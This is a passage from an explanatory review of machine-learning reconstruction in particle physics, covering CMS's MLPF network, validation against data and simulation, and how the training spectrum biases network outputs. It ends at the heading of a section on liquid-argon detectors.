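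Some entries in the target deliberately differ from the truth. If the track finder missed a charged hadron, the target lists it as a neutral hadron, because without a track it looks like one. If several particles deposit energy in one cluster, the target merges them into one particle with their total energy and the type of the largest contributor. Even a network that reproduced the target perfectly would therefore reconstruct a 6 GeV photon and a 4 GeV neutral hadron in the same cluster as a 10 GeV photon.

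CMS checked the target against the generated particles in three kinds of simulated event. It used labels from the simulation to remove particles that came from other collisions, then built jets from the rest. It also calculated the missing transverse momentum, the imbalance in total momentum at right angles to the beam. Neutrinos, other invisible particles and measurement errors can all cause this imbalance. The results generally agreed with those from the generated particles. The main exception was at low momentum, mostly because very soft photons leave no usable signal.

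This check can reveal a target that double-counts or loses energy, but not whether simulated particles leave the same signals as real ones. CMS also left open how much the network's performance depends on the exact rules for the target.

In a CMS news item about the result, Eric Wulff, one of the developers, says that MLPF "reduces human bias in reconstruction and lets the data speak for itself". Physicists no longer write the linking rules by hand, but they still choose the network's training target, and the simulated data it learns from depends on their models of the collisions and the detector.

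### Results in simulation

The training and validation sample contained top-quark pairs, multijet events, and Z bosons decaying to two tau leptons (heavy relatives of the electron). CMS generated 5 million events of each kind without additional collisions and 500,000 of each with 55–75 additional collisions. These events had a collision energy of 14 TeV and detector conditions from 2023, whereas the test events had an energy of 13.6 TeV and conditions from 2024.

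The test therefore shows that the network tolerates a 3% lower collision energy and a year's changes in the detector. It is a weaker test of errors in the simulation, because Pythia and Geant4 produced both samples. The training sample also included both kinds of test event, top-quark pairs and multijet events.

Before comparing jet resolutions, CMS calibrated each algorithm's jets separately so that their median energy was correct in simulation. The main results were:

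| Quantity | MLPF compared with conventional particle flow |
|---|---|
| Jet energy resolution, 30–100 GeV | 10–20% better |
| Jet energy resolution, high momentum | Smaller improvement |
| Jets close to the beam direction | Similar resolution, lower efficiency, fewer fakes |
| Neutral hadrons | Higher efficiency without more fakes |
| Charged hadrons and photons | Higher efficiency, slightly more fakes |
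| Electrons | Slightly lower efficiency, slightly fewer fakes |
| Muons | Similar |
| Missing transverse momentum | Somewhat more events with large values |
| Median time per event | 20 ms on a GPU, against about 110 ms on a CPU |

The most important gain is better jet resolution. Conventional jets typically have a resolution of 15–20% at 30 GeV, so a 15% relative improvement would reduce a resolution of 18% to about 15%. Giacalone puts the largest improvement at about 25%. CMS found the gain in both top-quark and multijet events, even though it had trained the network only on individual particles, not jets.

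The gain was smaller for high-momentum jets, which CMS attributes to their small number in the training sample. Enlarging the sample improved the tails of the distributions, which supports this explanation.

The neutral-hadron result also looks like a real improvement, because efficiency rose without an increase in fakes. However, CMS matched particles by direction and ignored their type, so a neutral hadron that the network misclassified as a photon still counted as found. For charged hadrons and photons, efficiency and fakes rose together, so some of the change may come from the score thresholds, which CMS had not tuned.

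The losses matter most for particular analyses. MLPF reconstructed some electrons as charged hadrons, especially at low momentum, but the two algorithms performed almost identically on isolated, high-momentum electrons. The larger values of missing transverse momentum could affect searches for invisible particles, which look for large missing momentum. Multijet events contain little real missing momentum, so the additional large values are probably measurement errors. These errors might not show up in the jet resolution, because CMS obtained it by fitting a bell curve, which mainly describes typical errors. CMS had not yet calibrated the missing momentum for either algorithm.

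### The same network on different processors

In the data test, conventional particle flow ran on a CPU and MLPF on a GPU. The type of processor can itself affect the result. This would matter even more in routine use, because experiments process events on many kinds of computer over many years. If an experiment processed real events on one kind and simulated events on another, a difference between the processors would look like a difference between the real and simulated detectors.

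Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. GPUs perform many operations at once and don't always add in the same order. The effect is usually tiny, but it can change a yes-or-no decision. MLPF keeps a particle with a score of 0.50001 and discards one with a score of 0.49999.

A study from biology shows how often such decisions can change. Pazienza (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, ran AlphaFold 3, a network that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, on two generations of Google chip. The network produces five candidate structures and returns the one with the highest score. With identical inputs, network weights and random seeds, changing the chip changed the top candidate in 18.0% of 300 predictions. The structures barely changed, and the top candidate seems to have switched mainly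 when the best scores were almost equal. Similarly, a particle that changes type but keeps its energy would affect a jet less than one that disappears.

CMS found that MLPF gives identical results when it processes the same event repeatedly on the same GPU. CPU and GPU results agree within numerical precision, and CMS saw no differences that affected physics performance. CMS stores the trained network in a fixed file, so the weights can't change between runs. CMS tested the network on Intel CPUs and one generation of Nvidia GPUs, so other hardware would need to be tested separately.

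On GPUs, MLPF's attention calculation uses half precision, which stores each number with fewer digits. Whether this is safe depends on the reconstruction step. *A converged architecture for processing 32 Tbps of physics data in real-time* (2026) reports that half precision reduced efficiency by around one part in a thousand in most of LHCb's largely conventional reconstruction chain. LHCb considered this loss unacceptable, but two pattern-recognition algorithms worked well enough with half precision.

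Small differences can also have causes other than rounding. In normal running, ALICE accepts tiny differences between its CPU and GPU results. *Improvements of the GPU Processing Framework for ALICE* (Rohr, 2025) describes an optional mode that removes these differences, so that developers can compare the two outputs bit by bit. The mode makes processing 1.5 to 10 times slower, but it exposed several long-standing bugs whose effects people had blamed on parallel processing.

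### Two-jet events in real data

For the data test, CMS used collisions from 2024 with an accumulated luminosity of 375 inverse picobarns, enough for a process with a cross section of one picobarn to happen about 375 times. The trigger had selected events in which conventional particle flow found one jet with transverse momentum above 125 GeV and another above 45 GeV, with a combined mass above 1.2 TeV.

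CMS then required at least two jets above 60 GeV in the central part of the detector, pointing in nearly opposite directions when viewed along the beam. It removed events with known detector noise, so the test says little about how the network handles such noise. Both algorithms processed all the remaining events, and CMS compared three distributions:

- **Momentum of the leading jet.** The two algorithms gave comparable results.
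- **Two-jet asymmetry.** The distributions were consistent.
- **Missing transverse momentum.** MLPF gave somewhat more events with large values, as it had in simulation.

The asymmetry is useful because it contains information about resolution without requiring the true energies. The colliding protons have almost no transverse momentum, so if a collision produces two jets and nothing else, their transverse momenta must be equal and opposite. If the reconstruction returns 104 GeV for one and 96 GeV for the other, it has measured at least one of them wrongly. The asymmetry is

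A = (p₁ − p₂) / (p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two transverse momenta. In this example, it is 8 / 200 = 0.04.

If the jets are numbered at random, the average asymmetry is zero and its spread depends on the resolution. Suppose each jet has a true momentum p and an independent error with a spread of σ. The difference between the two measurements then has a spread of √2 σ, while their sum is about 2p. The spread of the asymmetry is therefore

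σ_A = (1/√2) × (σ/p),

the relation used in *Measurement of the inclusive jet cross section in p pbar collisions* (2011). A jet resolution of 10% gives a spread of 7.1%. Some experiments divide by the average of the two momenta instead of their sum, which doubles the spread.

In real events, a third jet can carry away momentum, and some particles fall outside the reconstructed jets. To account for this, CMS measures the asymmetry under increasingly strict limits on additional jets and extrapolates to events with none (*Jet energy scale and resolution in the CMS experiment in pp collisions*, 2016). ATLAS limits the third jet and uses simulation to estimate the remaining imbalance (*Jet energy scale and resolution measured in proton-proton collisions*, 2020). Obtaining the resolution from the asymmetry therefore still requires some simulation.

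Comparing two algorithms on the same events is easier because the real imbalance is the same for both, but that imbalance also makes an improvement harder to see. Suppose the conventional resolution is 10%, the new one is 8.5%, and real imbalance adds a spread of 6% to the asymmetry. Each resolution is divided by √2 to get its contribution to the asymmetry, so the total spreads are √(7.1² + 6²) = 9.3% and √(6.0² + 6²) = 8.5%. A 15% improvement in resolution reduces the spread of the asymmetry by only about 8%. The selection CMS describes for the MLPF test has no upper limit on a third jet, which is a source of real imbalance.

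The asymmetry also doesn't change when an error scales both jets' momenta by the same factor. If an algorithm returns every momentum 3% too low, the factor of 0.97 cancels. The momentum distribution of the leading jet is more sensitive to such a shift, because jets become much rarer as momentum increases. If their number falls as the sixth power of momentum, an algorithm that returns values 1% higher than another will count about 5% more jets at a given momentum, though this still measures one algorithm only relative to the other.

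### Agreement with the old algorithm is not agreement with nature

*Systematic Errors* describes checks as variations of an analysis for which the correct outcome is known. In this comparison, the correct outcome is not obvious. If MLPF has better resolution, its asymmetry distribution should be narrower than the conventional algorithm's, so perfect agreement would suggest that MLPF had not improved the resolution.

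CMS interprets the agreement as evidence that the two algorithms have comparable jet performance in data. That is reasonable, but the test is a weak check of the 10–20% improvement, because most of the jets probably have too much momentum. The improvement appeared between 30 and 100 GeV, whereas the trigger required a leading jet above 125 GeV. The mass requirement is even more restrictive. To reach a mass of 1.2 TeV, two central jets with equal and opposite transverse momenta need at least 98 GeV each, even when as far apart in angle as the selection allows, and 600 GeV each if both are at right angles to the beam. Lower-momentum jets can still enter the sample if a jet outside the central region helps satisfy the trigger.

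The improvement may also be smaller in real data. *Search for new physics in triple boson production in proton-proton collisions* (2026) reports that CMS jets have slightly worse resolution in data than in simulation. If the cause is extra spread that neither algorithm can remove, the relative difference between their resolutions will shrink.

As in simulation, the comparison also cannot reveal errors that the algorithms share. CMS calibrated both with simulation, so if the real calorimeters recorded less energy than the simulated ones, both algorithms could return jet energies that were too low, and their distributions would still agree. Conventional particle flow has long been used in real measurements, so agreement with it is some evidence in favour of MLPF. But this evidence is only as precise as the agreement, and it applies only to the kinds of event in the sample.

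Similar distributions can also hide differences between individual events. If one algorithm returned 5 GeV more than the other for half the jets and 5 GeV less for the rest, a plot of jet momentum might hardly change. Because both algorithms processed the same collisions, physicists can subtract the two results event by event and inspect the largest differences. CMS matched individual events to compare processing times, but its plots of the physics results compare whole distributions.

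### Events selected by the old algorithm

The trigger introduces another bias. It relies on a fast version of conventional particle flow, so events that the conventional algorithm misses are under-represented.

For example, in a hypothetical set of 10,000 collisions with two suitable jets, the conventional algorithm finds the jets in 9,000, and the trigger stores only those. MLPF would find them in 8,900 of the stored events and in 600 of the 1,000 that were lost. Its real efficiency is 95%, compared with 90% for the conventional algorithm. In the stored sample, however, MLPF finds the jets in 8,900 events and the conventional algorithm finds them in all 9,000, so MLPF appears less efficient.

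This effect is small well above the trigger threshold, where few events are lost. For this reason, CMS required the second jet to have at least 60 GeV when the trigger threshold was 45 GeV. The selection CMS describes has no similar margin for the 125 GeV and 1.2 TeV requirements. The margin sometimes has to be large. *Performance of the CMS high-level trigger during LHC Run 2* (2024) reports that a trigger with a 500 GeV threshold became fully efficient only at about 600 GeV.

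Close to a threshold, the selection can also distort the momentum comparison. Suppose a jet has a true momentum of 120 GeV, but the trigger reconstructs it at 130 GeV and stores the event. The full version of conventional particle flow is similar to the trigger's reconstruction, so it may repeat much of the error and return 128 GeV. If MLPF returns 122 GeV, it will seem to underestimate the momentum even though it is closer to the true value.

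CMS has seen this kind of correlation when identifying bottom-quark jets. When the trigger and the later analysis used the same neural network, the trigger's efficiency rose more steeply with the score from the later analysis, because the two scores were more closely related.

One remedy is to select events by something other than their jets. To measure the efficiency of its jet triggers, CMS uses events that it stored because they contained an isolated muon above 27 GeV, and examines jets well separated from the muon, starting at 18 GeV. Running both particle-flow algorithms on such a sample would include jets that the jet trigger would have missed and cover the 30–100 GeV range, where MLPF improved most in simulation. The mix of jets would differ from that in ordinary two-jet events, so the two samples would complement each other.

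CMS concludes that using MLPF in production will require further validation and a comparison of the reprocessed data with simulation. Simulating the same two-jet selection would show how much narrower the asymmetry should be with MLPF, and how many more events should have large missing momentum. Physicists could then check whether the differences in the recorded data match. CERN's *From particle flow to learned reconstruction at CMS* adds that developers must show that the network remains stable over time and as detector conditions change, and that its training sample includes enough high-momentum events.

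## How the training sample biases the output

Several of the networks described so far performed worse at high momentum, probably because their training samples contained few such particles. Larger samples would help with that, but they would not help with prior dependence, the pull towards values common in training. Gambhir and colleagues showed that this pull remains even if the real events have exactly the same spectrum as the training events.

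### Where the training spectrum enters

Suppose that an 80 GeV jet and a 100 GeV jet are equally likely to produce a certain pattern of signals, and that the training sample contains three times as many 80 GeV jets as 100 GeV jets. For that pattern, a network trained to minimise squared error returns the average true energy of the training jets that produced it, 85 GeV. If the sample contained equal numbers of both, the network would return 90 GeV for the same pattern in the same detector.

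Bayes' theorem gives the general form. For recorded signals x, the network learns

f(x) = ∫ z p(z | x) dz = ∫ z p(x | z) p_train(z) dz / p_train(x).

Here p(x | z) is again the detector response, and p_train(z) is the spectrum of true values in the training sample. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. *Moment Unfolding* (2024) notes that the inverse response, from signals back to true values, generally differs between simulation and data even if the detector response is the same in both.

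Changing the measure of error doesn't remove the problem. A network that minimises the absolute error learns the median of p(z | x) instead of its average, and the median also depends on the training spectrum.

The scores of networks that sort particles or jets into types also depend on the mix of types in the training sample. If a network trained on equal numbers of bottom-quark jets and ordinary jets gives a jet a score of 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1 that it is a bottom-quark jet. In a real sample with 100 times as many ordinary jets as bottom-quark jets, the same score means odds of 9 to 100, or a probability of about 8%. This difference is usually harmless if physicists use the score only to select jets and work out the efficiency separately. But MLPF, the CMS particle-flow network, uses its scores directly to choose each particle's type, so the mix of particles in its training sample can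 affect the choice.

### The Gaussian example

Gambhir and colleagues worked through a case with an exact solution. The true energies in the training sample follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The detector records the true energy plus a random error with standard deviation ε. The network then learns

f(x) = (σ²x + ε²μ) / (σ² + ε²),

a weighted average of the recorded energy and the training mean. For a fixed true energy z, the recorded energies average z, so the bias is

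b(z) = ε² / (σ² + ε²) × (μ − z).

If μ = 50 GeV, σ = 20 GeV and ε = 10 GeV, the network's formula becomes f(x) = 0.8x + 10. A jet with a true energy of 90 GeV is reconstructed at 82 GeV on average, and a 10 GeV jet at 18 GeV. The average output is correct only for jets with a true energy of 50 GeV.

The strength of the pull depends only on the ratio of ε to σ. Statisticians call the effect attenuation bias or regression dilution. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) points out that noise in the inputs causes it, although people often blame a shortage of extreme examples or noisy labels. Its predecessor, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024), found that in non-linear models the pull can be stronger than a simple formula predicts if the noise is larger than the range of the data.

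The bias can be large for real jet spectra, which fall steeply with energy. If the detector error has the same spread ε at all energies, the network shifts each recorded energy by ε² times the slope of the logarithm of the recorded spectrum. Suppose the number of recorded jets falls as the sixth power of energy. At 100 GeV, a spread of 10 GeV gives a shift of −10² × 6/100 = −6 GeV, and a spread of 5 GeV gives −1.5 GeV.

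### A smaller spread with no new information

In the Gaussian example, the recorded energies of 90 GeV jets have a spread of 10 GeV. The network multiplies them by 0.8 and adds a constant, which reduces the spread to 8 GeV. This adds no information about the jet, because anyone can reverse the calculation and recover the recorded energy, so the 20% smaller spread is not a real improvement in resolution. A network that returned 50 GeV regardless of what the detector recorded would have no spread at all.

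A physicist has to remove the bias before comparing resolutions fairly, and the choice of method affects the result. The average output for a true energy z is 0.8z + 10. Inverting this whole response curve means subtracting 10 from each output and dividing by 0.8, which restores the correct average of 90 GeV and the spread of 10 GeV.

A common shortcut is to divide the network's output by the mean response, which is the average output divided by the true energy. For 90 GeV jets the mean response is 82/90 = 0.91. Dividing by it restores the average to 90 GeV, but the spread is 8.8 GeV, so the network still appears 12% better than the raw measurement. At 20 GeV the mean response is 26/20 = 1.3, and dividing by it reduces the apparent spread to 6.2 GeV.

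Cukierman and Nachman (2016) derived the general rule in *Mathematical Properties of Numerical Inversion for Jet Calibrations*. To a first approximation, the correct spread is the uncorrected spread divided by the slope of the response curve (0.8 here), not by the mean response. The slope and the mean response are equal everywhere only if the curve is a straight line through zero.

The artefact can be as large as the gain in jet resolution that CMS found for MLPF. It is less likely to explain that gain, because CMS did not train MLPF on jets and recalibrated the jets before the comparison. A network trained directly on jet energies would need closer checking.

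### Why an average closure test passes

The bias in the Gaussian example is positive below 50 GeV and negative above it, and it averages to exactly zero over the training spectrum. The average is zero for any fully trained squared-error network, because if the outputs were 1 GeV too low on average, adding 1 GeV to all of them would reduce the error, and training would already have made that change. A closure test that compares the average output with the average true energy over the training spectrum therefore can't detect prior dependence.

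Dividing the jets by reconstructed energy doesn't reveal the bias either. If the jets come from the training spectrum, those that the network reconstructs at 82 GeV have an average true energy of 82 GeV. The bias appears only in slices of true energy, where jets with a true energy of 90 GeV have an average reconstructed energy of 82 GeV. Both averages are correct because the jets reconstructed at 82 GeV include many with lower true energy that the detector happened to record too high.

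The distortion would also be visible in a measured spectrum. The network's outputs have a spread of 17.9 GeV, compared with 20 GeV for the true energies, and they include too few jets at both extremes.

Gambhir and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simulated CMS events containing two jets. They trained a small network on ordinary jets, whose spectrum falls steeply, to predict the true combined mass of the jets from the reconstructed mass. They then tested it on the same kind of events, weighted either to keep the ordinary spectrum or to imitate a new particle with a mass of 2.8 TeV and a width of 10 GeV. Reweighting controlled for the events' other properties, so only the spectrum differed.

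Before calibration, the reconstructed mass was about 5% too low in both samples. Afterwards, the average was nearly correct for ordinary jets but far off for the imitation particle. A physicist who tested the network only on ordinary jets would have approved it for a search in which it gave the wrong mass. Training on the imitation particle instead would bias the masses of ordinary jets, and a network that shifts the masses of ordinary events towards one value can create a false peak there.

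A network trained on ordinary jets can work well on other kinds. *Simultaneous energy and mass calibration of large-radius jets with the ATLAS detector* (2023) tested a calibration network on types of jet absent from its training sample. The network's average energies and masses were closer to the true values than those of the standard calibration for all the processes of interest, and its energy resolution was typically 30% better above 500 GeV. Testing on new types of jet is much more informative than checking closure on the training sample, but it covers only the spectra someone chose to include.

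### Flattening the training spectrum

The simplest remedy is to train on a wider and flatter spectrum. If σ rises from 20 to 40 GeV in the Gaussian example, the bias at 90 GeV shrinks from −8 to −2.4 GeV. To get such a spectrum, physicists can generate extra events at rare energies or give the existing ones more weight in training.

A flat training spectrum still biases the output near its edges. Suppose the training energies are uniform between 0 and 100 GeV and the detector error is 10 GeV. A recorded energy of 100 GeV could come from a true energy slightly above or below 100 GeV, but the training sample contains only the lower ones, so the network returns 92 GeV.

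*Reconstruction of decays to merged photons using end-to-end deep learning* (2022) describes how CMS trained a network to estimate the mass of a hypothetical particle that decays into two photons. The photons can be so close together that conventional reconstruction treats them as one, and the network infers the mass from the pattern of energy in the calorimeter. The photon selection favoured closely merged pairs, which could have biased the network towards certain masses, so CMS generated events in proportions that made the sample uniform in mass and momentum after selection.

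The network was still wrong near zero mass. Its outputs left a gap just above zero and piled up around 200 MeV, and single photons, which have no mass, formed a false peak in the same region. At the upper edge, CMS could train on masses up to 1.6 GeV and discard outputs above 1.2 GeV. No particle has a negative mass, so at the lower edge CMS instead added single photons to the training sample, labelled them with random negative masses down to −0.3 GeV, and discarded negative outputs. This made the response nearly linear down to low masses and removed about half of the single photons.

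The network also can't return a mass far outside its training range. A particle heavier than 1.6 GeV would therefore appear as a false peak near the upper limit, which is another reason to discard outputs there.

### Numerical inversion

Instead of adjusting the spectrum, a physicist can reverse the question. The LHC experiments have long calibrated jets with numerical inversion, which works as follows:

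1. In simulation, find the average reconstructed energy for each true energy. This gives a response curve g(z).
2. For each jet, find the true energy at which the curve equals the reconstructed energy.
3. Use that value as the corrected energy.

The first step takes averages at fixed true energy, so it doesn't matter how many jets the sample contains at each energy, provided there are enough to measure the curve. The same procedure works on a network's output, as in the Gaussian example.

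However, Cukierman and Nachman proved that inversion is guaranteed to give the correct average only if the response curve is a straight line. Suppose the curve is g(z) = 10√z and three jets with a true energy of 100 GeV are measured at 90, 100 and 110 GeV. Inversion turns these into 81, 100 and 121 GeV, which average 100.7 GeV. The median is still correct because inversion preserves the order of the jets. Cukierman and Nachman therefore proposed building the curve from medians, so that the median corrected energy always matches the true energy.

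The curve must also rise steadily for the inversion to have a unique answer. This can fail when there are very many simultaneous collisions, because the reconstructed energy of a soft jet may then have almost no relation to its true energy. ATLAS has developed a version that uses neural networks, but Gambhir and colleagues note that it is typically biased and becomes impractical when there are many quantities to invert. A one-dimensional curve also averages over everything except energy, so if quark and gluon jets have different responses, the curve depends on the mix of the two in the simulation.

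### Maximum likelihood and the Gaussian Ansatz

Maximum-likelihood estimation can use many inputs. It estimates the true value z as the one that maximises p(x | z), the probability of the recorded signals x given z. This probability doesn't depend on the training spectrum. The method is difficult to apply because the simulation can produce examples of x for a given z but doesn't provide a formula for p(x | z).

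Gambhir, Nachman and Thaler (2022), in *Learning Uncertainties the Frequentist Way*, proposed a method called the Gaussian Ansatz. A network T(x, z) receives both the signals and a candidate true value. Training compares real pairs of x and z from the simulation with shuffled pairs, in which z comes from a different event. The network minimises

L = −average of T over real pairs + log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs).

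At the minimum, T equals the logarithm of p(x | z) / p(x), up to a constant. Since p(x) doesn't depend on z, the z with the highest T is the maximum-likelihood estimate. To make this peak easy to find, the method builds T from four smaller networks:

T(x, z) = A(x) + (z − B(x)) D(x) + ½ (z − B(x))² C(x, z).

Training gradually forces D to zero. The peak is then at z = B(x), provided C is negative there, and the estimated resolution is the square root of −1/C. In the two-jet mass test, this method, trained on ordinary jets, gave the correct average for both those jets and the 2.8 TeV particle.

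To calibrate individual jets, Gambhir and colleagues trained four versions of their method on 5 million simulated CMS jets between 500 and 1,000 GeV. For jets with a true transverse momentum close to 700 GeV, all four gave averages between 695 and 698 GeV. The best version, which used the momentum and type of every particle in the jet, had an average estimated resolution of 30.8 GeV, compared with 36.9 GeV for the 2011 CMS calibration. The paper's headline improvement of about 15% is based on this comparison. The spread of the reconstructed momenta improved less, from 38.4 to 35.1 GeV, or about 9%. Incomplete training also left some jets with much worse estimated resolutions, and the method can settle on a local peak instead of the highest one.

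An estimate that doesn't depend on the training spectrum can still be biased. If a detector recorded a uniformly random value between zero and the true energy, the maximum-likelihood estimate would be the recorded value, which on average is half the true energy. Maximum-likelihood estimates also don't work outside the range of true values covered in training.

The maximum-likelihood estimate is also less precise over the training spectrum. In the Gaussian example, this estimate is x, with a typical error of 10 GeV. The squared-error network has a typical error of 8.9 GeV over the same spectrum because it uses the spectrum as extra information. That information helps only with jets that come from this spectrum.

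Some prior information is safer to use. *Seeing Double* (Gambhir and Nachman, 2024) calibrates the two jets in an event together, since their transverse momenta should nearly balance. The method assumes how closely the momenta balance but not how common each momentum is, and it improved the resolution by 3–5% in simulation. It is unbiased only if the analyst doesn't sort the jets by momentum, because with sorted jets it always lowers the larger value and raises the smaller one.

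### Corrections derived from real data

All these remedies assume that the simulated response is correct. Physicists also use real events to correct the simulation, a task machine-learning researchers call domain adaptation. This correction can also depend on the spectrum.

Gambhir and colleagues examined optimal transport, which shifts the simulated signals as little as possible until their distribution matches the data. Suppose both samples have a mean of 50 GeV and a true spread of 20 GeV, but the detector error is 10 GeV in simulation and 15 GeV in data. The recorded spreads are then 22.4 GeV in simulation and 25 GeV in data, and the correction makes them agree perfectly by stretching each simulated energy away from 50 GeV by a factor of 1.12. In a sample with a mean of 90 GeV, the same correction moves the simulated mean to 94.7 GeV, although the real detector would still record 90 GeV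 on average, because it shifts energies to make up for a difference in random error.

The same thing happened in the two-jet test, which used a fast simulation as the simulation and a detailed one in place of the data. The correction worked for ordinary jets but overshot for the 2.8 TeV particle. In 2022, Gambhir and colleagues knew of no data-based calibration, with or without machine learning, that was independent of the spectrum, and they asked others to find one or prove it impossible.

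CMS has since made a partial attempt. *Calibration of electromagnetic shower features in the CMS calorimeter with machine-learning techniques* (2026) corrects the simulated shapes of showers from electrons and photons, using about 10 million real and 19 million simulated showers from Z bosons decaying to electrons. Its two methods learn how the shapes differ between data and simulation at a given momentum, direction and level of background activity, and leave the distributions of those quantities unchanged. CMS can therefore apply the correction to samples with other spectra, and has used one of the methods in a study of Higgs bosons decaying to two photons.

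These methods don't fully solve the problem. They use the reconstructed momentum because the true momentum is unknown in data. That makes little difference for these showers, whose energies CMS measures to within a few percent, but it would matter more for jets. CMS also warns that the correction is strictly valid only with the collision generator and settings used to derive it, because different models of radiation can change the activity around a shower. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a review of errors in the models behind machine learning for physics, adds that correcting one quantity can make others worse, and recommends checking corrections on control data.

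### When the simulation includes the network

The bias arguably does not matter if the analyst passes simulated events through the same network. A network that returns 82 GeV for 90 GeV jets does so in simulation too, so the analyst can correct for it. *Investigating the Quantum Properties of Jets* (2016) accepts that a biased jet calibration is usable in principle, and even beneficial if it makes the resolution small. *Simulator-Based Inference with Waldo* (2022) starts from a network that underestimates high muon energies and uses simulation to turn its predictions into corrected ranges for the true energy.

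The objection is right if the simulated response at each true value is correct and the analyst uses that response in full. Suppose the network from the Gaussian example processes a new sample with an average energy of 70 GeV. Its average output is 66 GeV, which the response curve converts back to (66 − 10)/0.8 = 70 GeV. But if the analyst only checks the average bias on the training spectrum, finds zero and makes no correction, the result stays at 66 GeV.

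Collisions between lead nuclei produce so many particles that some overlap with every jet. ALICE trained a network on simulated proton-collision jets to correct for these extra particles. Real jets in lead collisions lose energy, and they break up into particles differently from the simulated ones, so this training could bias the correction. To test for this, *Measurement of the radius dependence of charged-particle jet suppression in Pb-Pb collisions* (2023) repeated the analysis with modified jets, including samples of only quark or only gluon jets and samples with extra radiation.

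The analysis used unfolding, which estimates the true spectrum from the reconstructed one with a table of how often each true value leads to each reconstructed value. When ALICE altered the jets only in the network's training sample, the results barely changed. Most of the effect came from changing the jets used to fill the table. The table evidently absorbed much of the difference between the trained networks, which is consistent with the objection.

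The network's sensitivity to how jets break up still led to a large uncertainty. In the most central collisions, one of the modifications changed the yield of narrow jets below 50 GeV by up to 30%. The conventional method depends little on the jet's composition, so it needs no comparable uncertainty. But the network roughly halved the random error left after the background correction and allowed ALICE to measure wide jets down to 40 GeV in these collisions for the first time.

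Unfolding can also bias the result toward the simulated spectrum. ALICE's method starts from a simulated spectrum and updates it repeatedly, and the choice of starting spectrum contributed an uncertainty of up to 16%. *Analysis-ready Generative Unfolding* (2025) reduces a similar dependence by using each result as the starting spectrum for the next round. *Simulation-Prior Independent Neural Unfolding Procedure* (Butter, Heimel and colleagues, 2025) avoids repeated rounds by using one network to learn the forward response from simulation and another to adjust the estimated true spectrum until the predicted signals match the data. Even so, very different true spectra can fit the same data if the detector error is large.

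A correction can't recover information that the network has discarded. Before CMS changed the training of its photon-pair network, the network reconstructed a range of low masses as values near 200 MeV. Simulation can reproduce this clustering perfectly, but an analyst still can't tell which mass produced a given output.

### Retraining with a different spectrum

The most direct test is to train the same network twice, on different spectra covering the same range, and compare the results at fixed true values. Du, Krause and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Simulation and Inference with Normalizing Flows*, did this for pions in a simulated calorimeter similar to the one in ATLAS. They generated 100,000 pions with energies distributed uniformly between 1 and 100 GeV, and another 100,000 distributed uniformly in the logarithm of energy, which gives more low-energy pions. For each spectrum they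 trained ten squared-error networks and averaged their predictions, which reduced random differences between trainings. They tested both groups at nine fixed energies from 10 to 90 GeV, with 100,000 pions at each.

The two groups disagreed at many of the energies, and their biases were largest near the ends of the range. Du and colleagues also tested a maximum-likelihood method based on a normalising flow, a type of network that calculates probabilities explicitly. It gave consistent results with both spectra, was generally less biased, and had a similar resolution.

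A physicist who can't generate a second sample can reweight the existing training events and retrain the network. Reweighting only the test events takes even less computation because it needs no retraining. This exposed the bias in the two-jet mass experiment. It shows how the average error changes between spectra, but not how the network would have behaved with different training.

The difference between the outputs of two networks trained on different spectra can understate the bias. In the Gaussian example, the first network, trained on a spectrum with a mean of 50 GeV, places 90 GeV jets at 82 GeV. A second network trained on a spectrum with a mean of 70 GeV places them at 86 GeV. The networks differ by 4 GeV, but the first is wrong by 8 GeV. The comparison should also cover the whole range, because networks trained on spectra with the same mean but different widths agree at the mean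 and differ elsewhere.

Agreement between the trainings doesn't prove that either is right. Both versions of the normalising flow had the same unexplained dip at 60 GeV, and only a comparison with the true energy could show it.

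## Testing on deliberately altered simulation

A network can give consistent answers when trained on different spectra and still be wrong about real events, because the real detector may respond differently from the simulated one. Physicists rarely know exactly how the two differ, but they often know from calibration how large a difference is plausible. They can alter the simulation by that amount, run the network on the altered events and see how much the final result changes.

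### From a shifted detector to an uncertainty

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. List what the simulation may have wrong. Common entries are electronic noise, gain (the size of the recorded signal for a given charge), dead channels, the alignment of the sensors, the amount of material, the shape of particle showers, and the event generator, which is the program that simulates the collision itself.
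2. Shift one item by its known uncertainty, such as the 5% that ATLAS allows for the overall amount of material in its tracker.
3. Produce shifted events, either by rerunning the detector simulation or by editing the signals it has already produced.
4. Process these events with the frozen network, which keeps exactly the weights it will use on real data. For comparison, process them with the conventional algorithm too.
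5. Repeat the measurement with the new efficiency, background or energy scale. The change in the result is the uncertainty from that item.

Suppose a selection has a simulated efficiency of 90.0%. The efficiency falls to 89.1% with more noise, 89.4% with a different gain and 88.8% with extra dead channels. These shifts change the cross section by about 1.0%, 0.7% and 1.3%. If the three sources are independent, their combined uncertainty is √(1.0² + 0.7² + 1.3²) = 1.8%.

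Including theoretical uncertainties can change which network is the best choice. *Energy-Energy Flow Networks* (2025) ranked several jet-classifying networks by how clearly each would reveal a signal in a toy search for Z bosons, and including these uncertainties changed the ranking significantly.

### Why the network stays frozen

Retraining was the right way to test for prior dependence because the training spectrum was in doubt, but here it would hide the problem. *Robustness of the smartpixels classifier for different simulated sensor geometries* (2025) tested a network that uses the charge in each pixel of a sensor to filter particles by transverse momentum. The network's performance dropped considerably as the researchers added noise of up to 100 electrons per pixel, but retraining on noisy events restored it. Retraining is a good response only when physicists know about the noise.

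For example, extra noise might reduce a frozen network's efficiency from 90% to 85%, while a network retrained with the noise reaches 89.5%. If the real detector has this noise and nobody knows, the experiment will use the frozen network, and the measured cross section will be 5.6% too low. Comparing the original network with the retrained one would give an estimated error of only 0.6%.

*A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties* (Ghosh and Nachman, 2021) describes testing a network on altered simulation without retraining it as standard practice when a classifier selects events. This follows Nachman's earlier distinction between suboptimal and biased analyses, since an error in the training simulation typically only makes a classifier less effective. If the analyst uses the network's output directly, for example as a jet's energy, the same test gives the shift in that energy.

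### Noise and dead wires in liquid argon

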